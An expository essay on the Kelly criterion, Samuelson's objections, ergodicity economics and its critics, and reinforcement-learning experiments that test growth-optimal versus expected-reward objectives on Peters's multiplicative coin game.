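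Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, responds directly to Samuelson's argument. Ziemba quotes him as agreeing that if a person's utility of final wealth stays the same as the game gets longer, the Kelly strategy never approaches the best one. But if their utility for the growth rate they achieve stays the same instead, the strategy with the highest expected logarithm is the best in the limit, because the growth rate converges in a long game.

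Samuelson had already called a criterion of this kind, maximising the expected average compound return, arbitrary. Over n rounds it amounts to having a utility of w^(1/n) for final wealth w. On the 60/40 coin, someone following it would bet all their wealth in a one-round game, 38.5 per cent in a two-round game, about 22 per cent in a ten-round game and 20.2 per cent in a hundred-round game. Their attitude to the final sums of money changes only because the game is longer. At the end of a two-round game they would accept an even chance of quadrupling their wealth or losing four fifths of it, but at the end of a hundred-round game they would refuse. Someone who cares about growth for its own sake could accept this, but most people save money in order to spend it.

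Another defence of Kelly's rule concerns groups of bettors. If Tom, Dick and Harriet start with equal amounts and bet on the same 1,000 tosses, 600 of which land heads, Dick ends up with about 99.3 per cent of their combined money. Over time, then, wealth in a market tends to move towards people who bet as if they had logarithmic utility. This may help explain Ziemba's finding that famous investors such as Warren Buffett and George Soros hold portfolios resembling a Kelly bettor's. But this tendency gives Harriet a reason to imitate Dick only if she cares about her share of the total, in which case −1/w was the wrong description of her preferences.

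### Demski and SimonM

Two posts on the forum LessWrong reopened the argument in terms that do not depend on investment. In *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, SimonM argues that Kelly's rule is really about repeated bets. A stock that is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 per cent each day has an average return of zero, yet one rise and one fall leave its owner with 0.9999 of what they had. Volatility therefore reduces compound growth, which Kelly's rule takes into account. SimonM accepts that the rule maximises log utility, but says that people rarely know their own utility function, though they do know that they want to be able to repeat their decisions without risking ruin.

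Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, replied in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* that arguments for the rule generally assume logarithmic utility somewhere, whether or not they admit it. Repetition alone does not make expected value a bad guide. If S₁ and S₂ are the independent factors by which two bets multiply wealth x, then

E[S₁S₂x] = E[S₁] E[S₂] x

so someone who wants the most money on average after two bets should maximise the average of each. If the resulting behaviour looks mad, the fault lies in the assumption that a person's utility is linear in money.

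Demski also objects to planning for the typical outcome. Suppose a fair coin pays back three times the stake on heads, and a bettor with $100 stakes half their money on each of 100 flips. A win doubles their money and a loss halves it, so with 50 heads they end up where they started. Judged by that outcome, the strategy looks pointless, and Kelly's rule recommends betting only a quarter. But 51 heads leaves them with $400 and 49 leaves them with $25. Each result is almost as likely as an even split, and the average of the two is $212.50. The average over all possible outcomes is about $490 billion. Planning for the typical outcome ignores most of that average, which is reasonable only if the bettor doesn't much value the enormous sums that produce it.

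Demski's criticism does not rule out one argument for Kelly betting, which is that people enjoy being richer than those around them, and in a long enough game the Kelly bettor will probably be ahead of any given rival. Apart from this, Demski thinks the rule appeals to people because their utility is roughly logarithmic in money, which would make Kelly betting a decent rule of thumb.

The two posts are closer than their titles suggest. SimonM describes a sensible way for people to find out what they want, by imagining a decision many times over and seeing whether they can live with the results. Demski explains that if they can't, their utility is not linear. Demski has the better case on justification, because the horizon proof shows that repetition alone gives Tom, Harriet and Victor no reason to change how they bet.

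### A 51 per cent chance of doubling the Earth

In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried said he would play if the second Earth really doubled the total value. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, until there was almost certainly nothing left. Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with something enormously valuable.

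After ten rounds, there is a 0.1 per cent chance of having 1,024 Earths, and otherwise nothing survives. The average over all outcomes is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 Earths, so someone whose utility is proportional to the number of Earths would prefer ten rounds to none. With this family of utility functions, even a single round is acceptable only if 0.51 × 2ᵞ is greater than 1, which requires γ above 0.97. Tom would refuse it, and so would Dick and Harriet, for whom a total loss is infinitely bad.

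Demski's diagnosis fits this case well. The ten rounds are equivalent to a single lottery with a 0.1 per cent chance of 1,024 Earths and a 99.9 per cent chance of none, which is just as unattractive when offered only once. Samuelson's theorem, applied in reverse, implies that anyone who rejects the ten rounds must also reject the single bet at some stage, whether with one Earth at risk or with 512. SimonM's test, whether one could keep making the same choice without ruin, rules out the policy of always accepting. The test is less useful to someone who faces the bet only once, whereas a utility function gives an answer there too.

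Repetition does cause one difficulty for Bankman-Fried's position, because no stopping point is best. Each extra round raises the expected value, but an agent that keeps playing forever for this reason will lose everything with probability one. Samuelson's argument applies to any finite number of rounds. An agent with linear and unlimited utility has no best plan unless something sets a deadline.

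The writer Taylor Pearson links this style of reasoning to the collapse of FTX later that year. The collapse is hard to interpret as a test of linear utility because a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding the exchange's customers. An honest gambler with the same utility function would also have had to count those customers' losses.

### Linear reward and bounded reward

An agent whose reward really is proportional to its resources is in Victor's position. It should stake everything on every toss of the 60/40 coin, and the theorems about long-run growth give it no reason to do otherwise. Over 100 rounds, its entire expected reward comes from a run of 100 heads, which has a probability of less than one in a billion trillion and would multiply its resources by about 10³⁰. The reward function therefore has to be accurate for fortunes of that size, because its values there determine how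 the agent bets. A designer can't establish this by checking only that reward is roughly linear near the agent's present resources.

Suppose instead that the reward is w/(1 + w), which is zero when the agent has nothing and approaches 1 as its resources grow. With one toss of the 60/40 coin left, the best fraction to bet is 0.101 × (1 + w)/w, capped at 1. The agent bets everything if w is below about 0.11, roughly the Kelly fraction if w is 1, and only 11 per cent if w is 10. This agrees with Samuelson's finding that no fixed fraction is optimal for utility functions that have an upper limit and are finite at zero, and that the best strategy for them is usually bolder than Kelly's when wealth is low and more cautious when it is high.

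Near-certainty does matter a lot to this agent in a long game, because a rare win can raise its reward only as far as 1 and a rare disaster can lower its reward by at most 1. If it starts with w = 1 and bets 20 per cent of its resources in each of 1,000 rounds, its expected reward is above 0.99. Betting 10 per cent also gives an expected reward above 0.99, so the long run still does not single out the Kelly fraction. Harriet's utility also has an upper limit but no lower one, which is why the Kelly bettor's near-certain success is worth nothing to her.

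The bounded agent would also sometimes take Bankman-Fried's bet. Offered a single gamble with a 51 per cent chance of doubling its resources and a 49 per cent chance of losing them all, it accepts if its current reward is below 2 per cent of the maximum, where the function is still almost a straight line, and refuses if its reward is higher.

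## Peters's coin and ergodicity economics

Samuelson and Demski both judged bets by their expected utility. The physicist Ole Peters objects that an expected value is an average over everything that might happen, while a bettor lives through only one of those possibilities. He thinks bettors should ask how fast their wealth will grow over time. His research programme, ergodicity economics, derives the Kelly criterion from this question, and he claims that this approach needs no utility function.

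### A rising mean and a shrinking fortune

The programme's standard example is a fair coin that adds 50 per cent to a player's wealth on heads and removes 40 per cent on tails. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, use it to show how much the average can differ from what a player is likely to experience. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so mean wealth grows by 5 per cent per round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who gets equal numbers of each loses about 5 per cent per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

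Two rounds show how both figures can be right. The four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the starting amount. Their average is 1.1025, or 1.05 squared, yet three of the four are losses.

The player does better by holding some money back. If they stake a fraction f of their wealth, heads multiplies their wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. The expected logarithm is highest when 0.5/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4f), which gives f = 0.25. A head and a tail then multiply wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so typical growth is about 0.6 per cent a round. At a stake of one half, a head and a tail leave wealth unchanged. The table gives wealth after 100 rounds as a multiple of the starting amount.

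| Share of wealth staked | Typical growth per round | Mean | Median | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.6% | 3.5 | 1.86 | 69% |
| 50% | 0 | 11.8 | 1 | 46% |
| 100% | −5.1% | 131.5 | 0.005 | 14% |

Nearly all of the 131.5 comes from the 14 per cent of runs in which the player finishes ahead.

### Finding an ergodic quantity

Physicists call a quantity ergodic if its average over time in one run equals its average over many parallel runs. Peters and Gell-Mann accept an expected value as a guide to action if many people play separately and share their winnings, or if the quantity is ergodic. The expected value of an ergodic quantity also describes what happens to a single player over time.

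Wealth itself is not ergodic if it keeps growing or shrinking, but some measure of its changes may be. Suppose each round adds a random amount d to wealth W, with the same odds every time and independently of earlier rounds. By the law of large numbers, the average change over T rounds approaches its expected value:

(W_T − W₀)/T = (d₁ + … + d_T)/T → E[d]

Someone who wants the fastest growth in this game should therefore maximise the expected change in wealth. If each round instead multiplies wealth by a random factor r, the size of a change depends on how much the player already has, and the average change does not settle down in this way. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

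(log W_T − log W₀)/T = (log r₁ + … + log r_T)/T → E[log r]

The same fair coin can be a good or bad bet depending on whether its payoffs are fixed amounts or percentages of current wealth. Suppose a player starts with $1. If they gain 50 cents on heads and lose 40 cents on tails, however much they own by then, they make an average of 5 cents a round in the long run, provided they can borrow through a losing streak. If they instead gain 50 per cent of their current wealth on heads and lose 40 per cent on tails, they lose about 5 per cent a round in the long run. With percentage payoffs, the player should maximise the expected change in the logarithm of wealth.

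Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, which they revised in September 2026, extend the method to other kinds of change. They look for an "ergodicity transformation", a function v of wealth whose changes have the same distribution in every period and do not depend on earlier ones. Suppose wealth x follows

dx = a(x) dt + b(x) dB

where a(x) is the steady drift, dB is a small random shock and b(x) is the size of the shocks at that level of wealth. The slope of v must then be proportional to 1/b(x). In effect, v measures wealth in units of the shocks that a person at that level faces. If the shocks have a constant size, v is linear. If they are proportional to wealth, v is the logarithm. If they grow with the square root of wealth, v is √x, which is the utility function of Samuelson's investor Tom.

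Such a function exists only if the drift also equals b(x)(k + b′(x)/2) for some constant k. When shocks are proportional to wealth, the drift must therefore be proportional to wealth too. The condition fails for someone who keeps their savings in shares and adds a fixed sum from their wages every month, because that sum is not proportional to the savings.

Conversely, Peters and Adamou prove that every invertible utility function whose inverse is smooth enough gives the fastest growth under some dynamics. To use a person's utility function as evidence against the theory, one therefore also has to know how that person's wealth changes, or how they think it does.

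### What the growth rate replaces

The dispute is over whether a growth rate can replace utility. Everyone involved accepts the law of large numbers, which Kelly had already applied to the logarithm of wealth in 1956.

Peters and Gell-Mann propose defining rational behaviour as maximising the growth of wealth over time. Peters and Adamou derive this from a preference for more wealth over less. They prefer one process to another if the probability that it is ahead approaches 1 as time passes. Samuelson showed that choosing whatever will probably come out ahead over a fixed period can lead to cyclic preferences. Peters and Adamou avoid these cycles by taking the limit of infinite time, where they can rank every process by a single number, its growth rate.

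They also sum up their case with the slogan "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". Victor, whose utility is linear in wealth, would stake everything on every toss of Peters's coin. After 1,000 rounds, he would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being richer than when he started. But he can know this and still want to play, because each extra round raises his expected utility by 5 per cent. Samuelson's objection to Kelly betting therefore applies here unchanged.

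Maximizing the growth rate is easier to defend as a hypothesis about how people behave. Economists often infer a utility function from someone's choices and then use it to explain those same choices. Peters and Gell-Mann consider this circular, and instead predict choices from how wealth changes. They acknowledge that their method is of little use for an isolated bet, such as a coin toss after which the player immediately dies, but they think such bets hardly exist.

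### The St Petersburg game

An early application was a puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays $1 if this happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds 50 cents to the expected payout, so the total is infinite, yet people rarely offer more than $10 for a ticket. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility as a solution.

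Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, assumes instead that the player meets equivalent lotteries again and again, and carries their wealth from one to the next. With wealth w and a ticket price of c, the growth rate is

Σₙ (1/2)ⁿ log((w − c + 2ⁿ⁻¹)/w)

This is the same as the expected change in logarithmic utility, so the two approaches give the same maximum price, about $5.50 for someone with $500 and about $10.40 for someone with $500,000. They justify the logarithm differently. Bernoulli also accepted another mathematician's suggestion of a square root, whereas Peters held at the time that only the logarithm agrees with the effects of time. His later work with Adamou found dynamics that suit the square root as well.

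The mathematician Karl Menger had argued in 1934 that logarithmic utility does not solve the puzzle, because larger prizes bring it back. In his version, a player with wealth w receives w × exp(2ⁿ) − w if the first head comes on toss n. A free ticket then raises the logarithm of wealth by 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, so each possible n adds 1 to the expected gain, and the total is infinite. Menger concluded that utility must have an upper limit, and leading economists including Samuelson and Kenneth Arrow accepted his argument.

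Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, finds two mistakes in Menger's 1934 paper. The smallest prize is about 6.4 times the player's wealth, so someone who spends their whole fortune on a ticket is certain to profit, yet Menger thought it obvious that no normal person would risk that much. Menger also left the ticket price out of his calculation. The logarithm falls without limit as the player's wealth after the worst outcome approaches zero, so a player with logarithmic utility refuses to pay 7.4 times their wealth or more.

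Peters is right that the logarithm sets a maximum price, but the maximum is odd. At any lower price the expected logarithm is infinite, so a player who maximizes it should borrow enough to pay almost 7.4 times their wealth and accept an even chance of ending up with a single cent. Peters agrees that this would be unwise for real people, because his argument assumes that they can play as often as they like. For a once-in-a-lifetime offer, he writes, mathematics must "admit defeat in the face of a moral decision".

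Menger's underlying worry also remains. Someone with logarithmic utility would give up any fortune for a gamble that gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a free Menger ticket and one cent otherwise. This violates the continuity axiom. Peters and Gell-Mann respond that the amount of money in the world is finite, so no real ticket could have infinite expected utility. That is true, but the same limit removes most of the original puzzle. Peters notes that capping the prize at a billion dollars cuts the expected payout of the St Petersburg game from infinity to $15.

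### The economists' objections

In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) deny that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. The theory ranks lotteries, including those faced only once, and makes no claim about what happens over time. It requires people to plan for outcomes that may never occur, but it doesn't require anyone to receive the average. In their view, only Peters's own theory needs an ergodic quantity.

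They also describe a choice in which maximizing the growth rate would be a terrible decision. A person has $10,000 and plays three rounds. Option A divides their wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving them with a thousandth of a cent. Option B multiplies their wealth by ten with a probability of 99.99 per cent each round, and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000. B gives them a 99.97 per cent chance of $10 million, yet A has the higher growth rate. A reduces wealth by three powers of ten per round, while B reduces it by about 19 on average, because the rare disaster subtracts an average of 20 and the likely gain adds only about one.

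B is worse in a long enough game. But the chance of at least one disaster reaches a half only after about 7,000 rounds, so the growth rate does not predict what happens in three rounds. The example is just as awkward for anyone who accepts logarithmic utility, because they must prefer A even for a single round.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares ergodicity economics with expected utility theory on a standard investment problem. An investor divides their money between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with average return μ and volatility σ. To maximise growth, they should put a share (μ − r)/σ² into the risky asset. Under expected utility theory, they should divide that share by their risk aversion, which is 1 for Dick, 2 for Harriet and 1/2 for Tom. If the returns are 2 and 6 per cent and volatility is 20 per cent, Dick and the growth-maximiser put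 all their money into the risky asset. Harriet puts in half, and Tom borrows to invest twice what he has.

Growth maximisation makes the sharper prediction here because it gives everyone the same portfolio, and Toda accepts that this prediction can be tested. He calls the theory pseudoscience because it predicts little else. His example is someone who earns an income in youth and middle age, spends some of it and then retires. Given a utility function, a competent doctoral student could calculate how much this person should save and how they should invest it. Maximising growth cannot determine how much they should spend, because spending always slows the growth of wealth. Doctor and colleagues make a similar objection. This objection shows that the theory is incomplete, which is a fairer charge than pseudoscience because researchers have since tested one of its predictions with some success.

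Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, regard ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification. They argue that growth maximisation is always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that no general theory of choice under uncertainty can leave out psychology. The incompatibility holds even for logarithmic utility, where the formulas agree. Someone who cared only about their long-run growth rate would be indifferent to a gift that doubled their wealth today, since it would not change the rate, whereas Dick would be delighted.

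Oliver Hulme and ten colleagues, including Peters, replied that Ford and Kay had misunderstood the theory. They argued that plenty of uncertainty remains in the situations the theory covers, and that its predictions in experiments differ from those of expected utility theory. Ford and Kay answered that their main criticism still stood. Uncertainty does remain with Peters's coin, since someone who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round has a 31 per cent chance of being behind after 100 rounds. But this supports Ford and Kay, because whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much the player minds losing.

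### The Copenhagen experiments

If people maximise growth, they should choose as though their utility were linear when gains and losses add up, and logarithmic when they compound. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this on 18 people in a brain scanner in Copenhagen. Each person came on two days and began each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. They first watched nine images change their balance more than 300 times. On one day, each image added or removed a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner, and on the other, each multiplied the balance by a fixed factor between about a half and two.

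The participants then made 312 choices a day between two gambles, each with an even chance of landing on either of two images. They did not see the results while choosing. At the end of the day, the experimenters picked ten of each participant's chosen gambles at random and applied the outcomes to that participant's balance. People were more cautious on the multiplicative day. Their choices fitted a roughly linear utility function on the additive day and a roughly logarithmic one on the multiplicative day, and the growth model predicted their choices better than the standard utility models did.

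Doctor and colleagues, commenting on an early version, objected that the researchers had analysed every choice as if it paid out separately. Participants took home only a final sum, which the experimenters kept between 0 and 4,000 kroner, so they argued that expected utility theory should apply to that sum. They also thought compounding made outcomes harder to work out, which could make people more cautious whatever their utility function. *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate experiment in which people were more cautious under multiplicative dynamics only when they had to decide quickly.

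Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, including Peters, designed a larger study to meet such objections (*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, 2026). They registered their plans in advance and showed each person's balance on the screen, updated after every choice. They recruited 68 people and excluded ten, eight of whom had failed a simple test of whether they had learned what the images did. The remaining 58 made 160 choices in the decision task, with 2.2 seconds for each.

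The researchers estimated a measure of risk aversion that is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. If people have one stable utility function, the measure should be the same in both sessions. If they maximise growth, it should be 0 in the additive session and 1 in the multiplicative one. The researchers planned to stop recruiting once the evidence favoured one hypothesis by a factor of ten, and the evidence for the growth model passed this threshold with 58 participants.

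These results are good evidence that people take different risks when outcomes compound, since someone who wanted the highest average payout would choose the same way in both sessions. They are weaker evidence that the participants were maximising growth. In the 2021 experiment, the nine images were evenly spaced in kroner on the additive day and in the logarithm of the factor on the multiplicative day. A participant who ranked the images from worst to best and chose the gamble with the higher average rank would seem to have exactly linear utility on the additive day and exactly logarithmic utility on the multiplicative day. The spacing in the 2026 study is less regular, but this shortcut would still produce a similar pattern.

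Experiments can distinguish the theories only where people with different utility functions would make different choices. Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, simulated players who chose repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one, in games ranging from additive to nearly multiplicative. As the players became richer, they generally began to make the same choices, so their utility functions became harder to tell apart. For example, two of the images in the 2026 study together offer an even chance of gaining 440.5 points or losing 407. A player with linear utility will always accept this gamble. A player with logarithmic utility refuses it with a balance of 1,000 but accepts it above about 5,350, so it no longer distinguishes the two players once they have won enough to pass that balance.

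### Objectives and repeated bets

Peters's argument needs a quantity that carries over from round to round and a fresh draw in each round. A workshop that makes goods for a different customer every week could meet both conditions. If it reinvests its takings, and each week's result multiplies its capital by a factor that depends on what the customer turns out to want, its growth rate will settle down over time. But the workshop already knows its own objective, which is to grow, and its uncertainty about what customers want is ordinary uncertainty about the world.

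The return of an agent with several reward hypotheses usually adds up instead of compounding, and ergodicity economics recommends the plain average for such quantities. But if one hypothesis is true throughout, both of Peters's reasons for trusting an average are missing, because no group of agents pools its rewards across the different objectives and the agent does not move between them over time. This undermines the expected logarithm of reward as much as expected reward. Peters leaves isolated decisions to moral judgement, so an agent choosing between the two criteria would have to find its reasons elsewhere.

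## Learning algorithms trained on Peters's coin

Researchers also use Peters's coin to test reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from the rewards that follow its actions. Several argue that standard algorithms learn ruinous policies on it because they aim to maximize expected reward. In all of these experiments, the researchers choose the reward function and the agent receives the true reward after acting, so the results concern luck, not uncertainty about the objective.

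### A thousand tosses

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023; published in a journal in 2025), Baumann, Noorani and colleagues started an agent with 100 and let it choose what fraction of its wealth to stake on each toss. Heads adds 50 per cent of the stake and tails removes 40 per cent. The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action slightly more likely when the rewards that follow it exceed a forecast.

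In one version, the reward for each toss was the change in wealth, so the rewards in a game added up to the agent's total profit. In the other, the reward was the change in the logarithm of wealth. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers ran the learned policy 100 times, for 1,000 tosses each time. The table compares the results with exact figures for two fixed stakes.

| Policy | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
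|---|---|---|
| PPO, rewarded with wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| PPO, rewarded with log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Always stake 25% (exact) | about 49,800 | about 25 million |
| Always stake everything (exact) | about 10⁻²¹ | about 1.5 × 10²³ |

The agent trained on plain wealth did worse even on the mean, which it was trained to maximise. Baumann and colleagues explain that its policy occasionally wins enormous sums, but 100 test runs are unlikely to include such a win. When they ran the same policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,010, above the other agent's 15,883.

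This is still far below the highest possible mean. The researchers prove that an agent that maximises expected wealth must stake everything on every toss, for a mean of 100 × 1.05¹⁰⁰⁰. PPO had not learned to do that, since its median would then have been far lower than 0.00025. The experiment therefore compares the logarithm with whatever PPO learns from a sample of games, not with a true maximiser of expected wealth, which would have an even lower median.

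The agent trained on logarithms also fell short of its target. Staking a constant 10 per cent would give a median of about 5,400 and a mean of about 14,700, close to this agent's results, so the agent probably learned to bet less than half the Kelly stake of 25 per cent. The researchers report that agents trained this way sometimes got stuck staking nothing.

The paper gives the expected return at the Kelly stake as growth by a factor of about 1.006 a round, which could mislead a reader comparing the two criteria. This is the typical growth factor; mean wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.0125 a round. Over 1,000 rounds, typical wealth grows about 500-fold and mean wealth about 250,000-fold.

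### Why training misses the mean

If a gambler stakes everything on every toss, about 85 per cent of their mean wealth after 1,000 tosses comes from runs with at least 700 heads. Such a run has a probability of about 10⁻³⁷, so none will occur in the training data of an algorithm that learns from 100,000 episodes, or from any number a computer could simulate.

Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, studied how long an average over a limited number of runs stays close to the true mean. They used a continuous version of the game in which mean wealth grows by 5 per cent per unit of time and typical wealth shrinks by 5 per cent, much like Peters's coin at full stake. They proved that the average over any fixed number of runs eventually shrinks at the typical rate. In their simulations, the average of 1,024 runs typically stayed within one starting stake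 of the true mean for about 36 units of time, and each doubling of the number of runs added only about 2.7 units. At that pace, the average of a million runs would stay that close for about 63 units.

Details of the training algorithm can also change what it maximises, even when rare events play no part. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) considers language models trained on questions with checkable answers. It reports that REINFORCE, an old algorithm, maximises the average chance of a correct answer, while the popular GRPO comes close to maximising the average of arcsin(√t), where t is the chance of answering a given question correctly. Raising t from 50 to 60 per cent on one question counts as much under REINFORCE as raising it from 90 to 100 per cent on another. Under the GRPO objective, the second improvement counts about three times as much as the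 first. An agent trained to get more reward therefore doesn't necessarily maximise expected reward.

### Learning a transformation

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, survey three remedies for agents that do badly in games like this. One is to learn a transformation of wealth from data, for cases in which nobody can tell in advance that the logarithm is the right one. The procedure comes from the PPO study:

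1. Play one long game and record the agent's wealth u before each round and the change in wealth that follows.
2. Plot the logarithm of the squared change against u, and fit a smooth curve. This gives an estimate v(u) of how large the squared changes are at each level of wealth.
3. Calculate h(x) = ∫ du/√v(u), integrating up to x, so that h rises slowly where changes are large.
4. Train the agent using the change in h as its reward.

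On Peters's coin at full stake, √v(u) is proportional to u, so the procedure recovers the logarithm without being given the formula. The procedure is a practical version of the ergodicity transformation that Peters and Adamou derive from known dynamics.

PPO agents trained with the learned transformation reached a median of 17,517 and a mean of 956,884. Both figures are higher than those with the exact logarithm, but the transformation was an estimate of that logarithm, so the difference is probably due to chance in training and testing. The researchers say the numbers vary between runs.

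They also tried a fixed transformation from the literature on risk-sensitive learning, β exp(βR), where R is wealth. With β negative, the agents learned to stake nothing, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between the transformation and the game's exponential growth. Expected utility theory explains this equally well, because an agent with this utility function should stake about 0.25/|β| on each toss, however rich it is. If β is −1, that is 0.25 out of a starting wealth of 100, so staking nothing is nearly optimal.

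Baumann and colleagues then tested the method on two standard control tasks, using REINFORCE and learning a new transformation after each episode. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They trained it in episodes of 100 steps, then tested it for 200 steps with a pole twice as long. The agent with the transformation came closer to the maximum score of 200 than the one without. In reacher, a jointed arm has to follow a target, and they made one link 50 per cent longer for the test. The agent with the transformation coped with the change, while the one without it scored close to the minimum. Each result comes from five training runs.

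The reacher result is more impressive than the cart-pole result, but neither task involves compounding wealth. In cart-pole, the agent earns one point for each step the pole stays upright, so all the squared changes are equal and the procedure should return a straight line. That would leave the objective unchanged, so it is hard to credit the improvement to a better treatment of growth.

The method needs a full record of returns before it can learn, so it suits algorithms that finish an episode before updating the policy. The transformation depends only on the return so far, but Baumann and colleagues expect that in complex environments it would also have to depend on the agent's situation and actions.

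### Adding a geometric mean to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keep the ordinary objective and add a term for growth. Their agent maximises

(1 − λ) E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] + λG

where rₜ is the reward at step t, G is the long-run growth rate along a single run, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. At λ = 0 this is standard reinforcement learning.

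The agent can't observe an infinitely long run, so it has to estimate G. It adds up the rewards from N consecutive steps, takes the Nth root of the total's absolute value, and restores the sign if the total was negative. The algorithm mixes this estimate with the ordinary sum of rewards each time it updates its forecast of an action's value.

Sheng and Baumann call the estimate a modified geometric mean, but it is the root of a sum, whereas a geometric mean is the root of a product. As a result, with N = 2, a certain loss of 50 counts as about −7.1, while an even chance of losing 100 or nothing counts as −5 on average. The estimate therefore favours gambling to avoid a certain loss, whereas a Kelly bettor would refuse the gamble.

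With λ = 1, an agent trained this way learned a winning strategy on Peters's coin, according to the survey. Sheng and Baumann also tested the method on cart-pole and on Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a simulated spacecraft. Every non-zero λ they tried beat the standard algorithm on Lunar Lander, and most did on cart-pole. The mean score rose along with the median, so the standard algorithm had not found the policy with the highest expected reward. These gains are therefore not evidence that expected reward was the wrong goal. The extra term may simply have made learning easier.

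So far the method works only when the agent chooses from a finite list of actions, and the designer has to tune both λ and N. Its theory also assumes that an ergodicity transformation exists for the task.

### Repeating the bet during training

The remaining remedy is to put more rounds in each training episode while keeping the reward the same. Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, trained agents to choose between a safe action that multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a risky one that either doubles or halves it. An agent that maximises expected wealth should switch to the safe action when the chance of halving exceeds about 53 per cent, and one that maximises growth should switch at about 37 per cent. Agents that made one choice per episode switched near the higher figure. When an episode contained several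 rounds, with wealth carried over, the switching point moved towards the lower figure.

In a second experiment, the agent picked a fraction of its wealth to invest, and the environment applied that fraction for 1 to 20 rounds before the agent learned from the result. Each round either tripled the invested money or cut it to a fifth. When the fraction applied for only one round, agents learned nearly the all-or-nothing policy that maximises expected wealth. With more rounds, they came close to the Kelly fraction, which is 37.5 per cent if both outcomes are equally likely.

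The reward in this experiment was always final wealth minus initial wealth. At even odds, each invested unit becomes 1.6 on average, so staking 100 per cent maximises expected reward whether the game lasts one round or twenty. Agents that learned the Kelly fraction therefore failed to maximise the reward they were given. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that typical outcomes dominate the agent's experience. For an agent that stakes everything for 20 rounds, about 87 per cent of the mean comes from episodes with at least 18 wins, which occur only about 20 times in 100,000 episodes.

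The algorithm in the first experiment may have added to the effect, because it penalised large forecasting errors in proportion to their size instead of their square. Minimising squared errors pulls a forecast towards the mean, while minimising absolute errors pulls it towards the median. Once wealth varied by more than a few units, the agent's forecasts would therefore have leaned towards typical results.

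This remedy gives the designer less control than it seems to over how cautious the agent becomes, because that depends on the number of rounds, the number of episodes and the way the algorithm handles errors. A better algorithm with more data should go back to staking everything. Baumann and colleagues list a different limitation, that the agent must learn how its situation changes over time, which is hard in complex environments. They add that researchers have tried all three remedies only on fairly simple tasks.

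A designer who wants Kelly betting can build it into the reward. *KellyBench* (2026) tests AI agents by having them bet on matches at bookmakers' odds. The reward for each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the agent's bankroll, so an agent that maximises expected reward is a Kelly bettor.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a practical drawback of training on logarithms. Its method scores each run by its log return minus the average for a group of runs. A run that ends close to ruin has a very negative log return, so it can outweigh all the others. Suppose three runs each gain 20 per cent and a fourth loses 99.99 per cent. The three good runs score about +2.3 each and the bad one about −7.0. If the bad run instead loses all but a hundred-millionth of its wealth, its score doubles to about −14, although the agent is hardly any poorer. The paper therefore uses a variant that limits how negative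 a score can be but still ranks runs in the same order.

### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues introduce their survey with an example that has no compounding. A robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses a point for each time step the trip takes. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will eventually be destroyed. Baumann and colleagues conclude that short-term averages can mislead.

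That is correct, but the trouble comes from counting only one trip. If a destroyed robot earns nothing for its last trip, always taking the direct route for n trips brings an expected total of

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

The safe route brings 80n points over n trips. On average, the direct route is slightly ahead after 22 trips, by about 1,768 points to 1,760, but slightly behind after 23, by about 1,839 to 1,840. Its average total can never exceed 8,910 points, which the safe route passes on its 112th trip. The safe route therefore has the higher expected total reward for any robot with a reasonably long working life.

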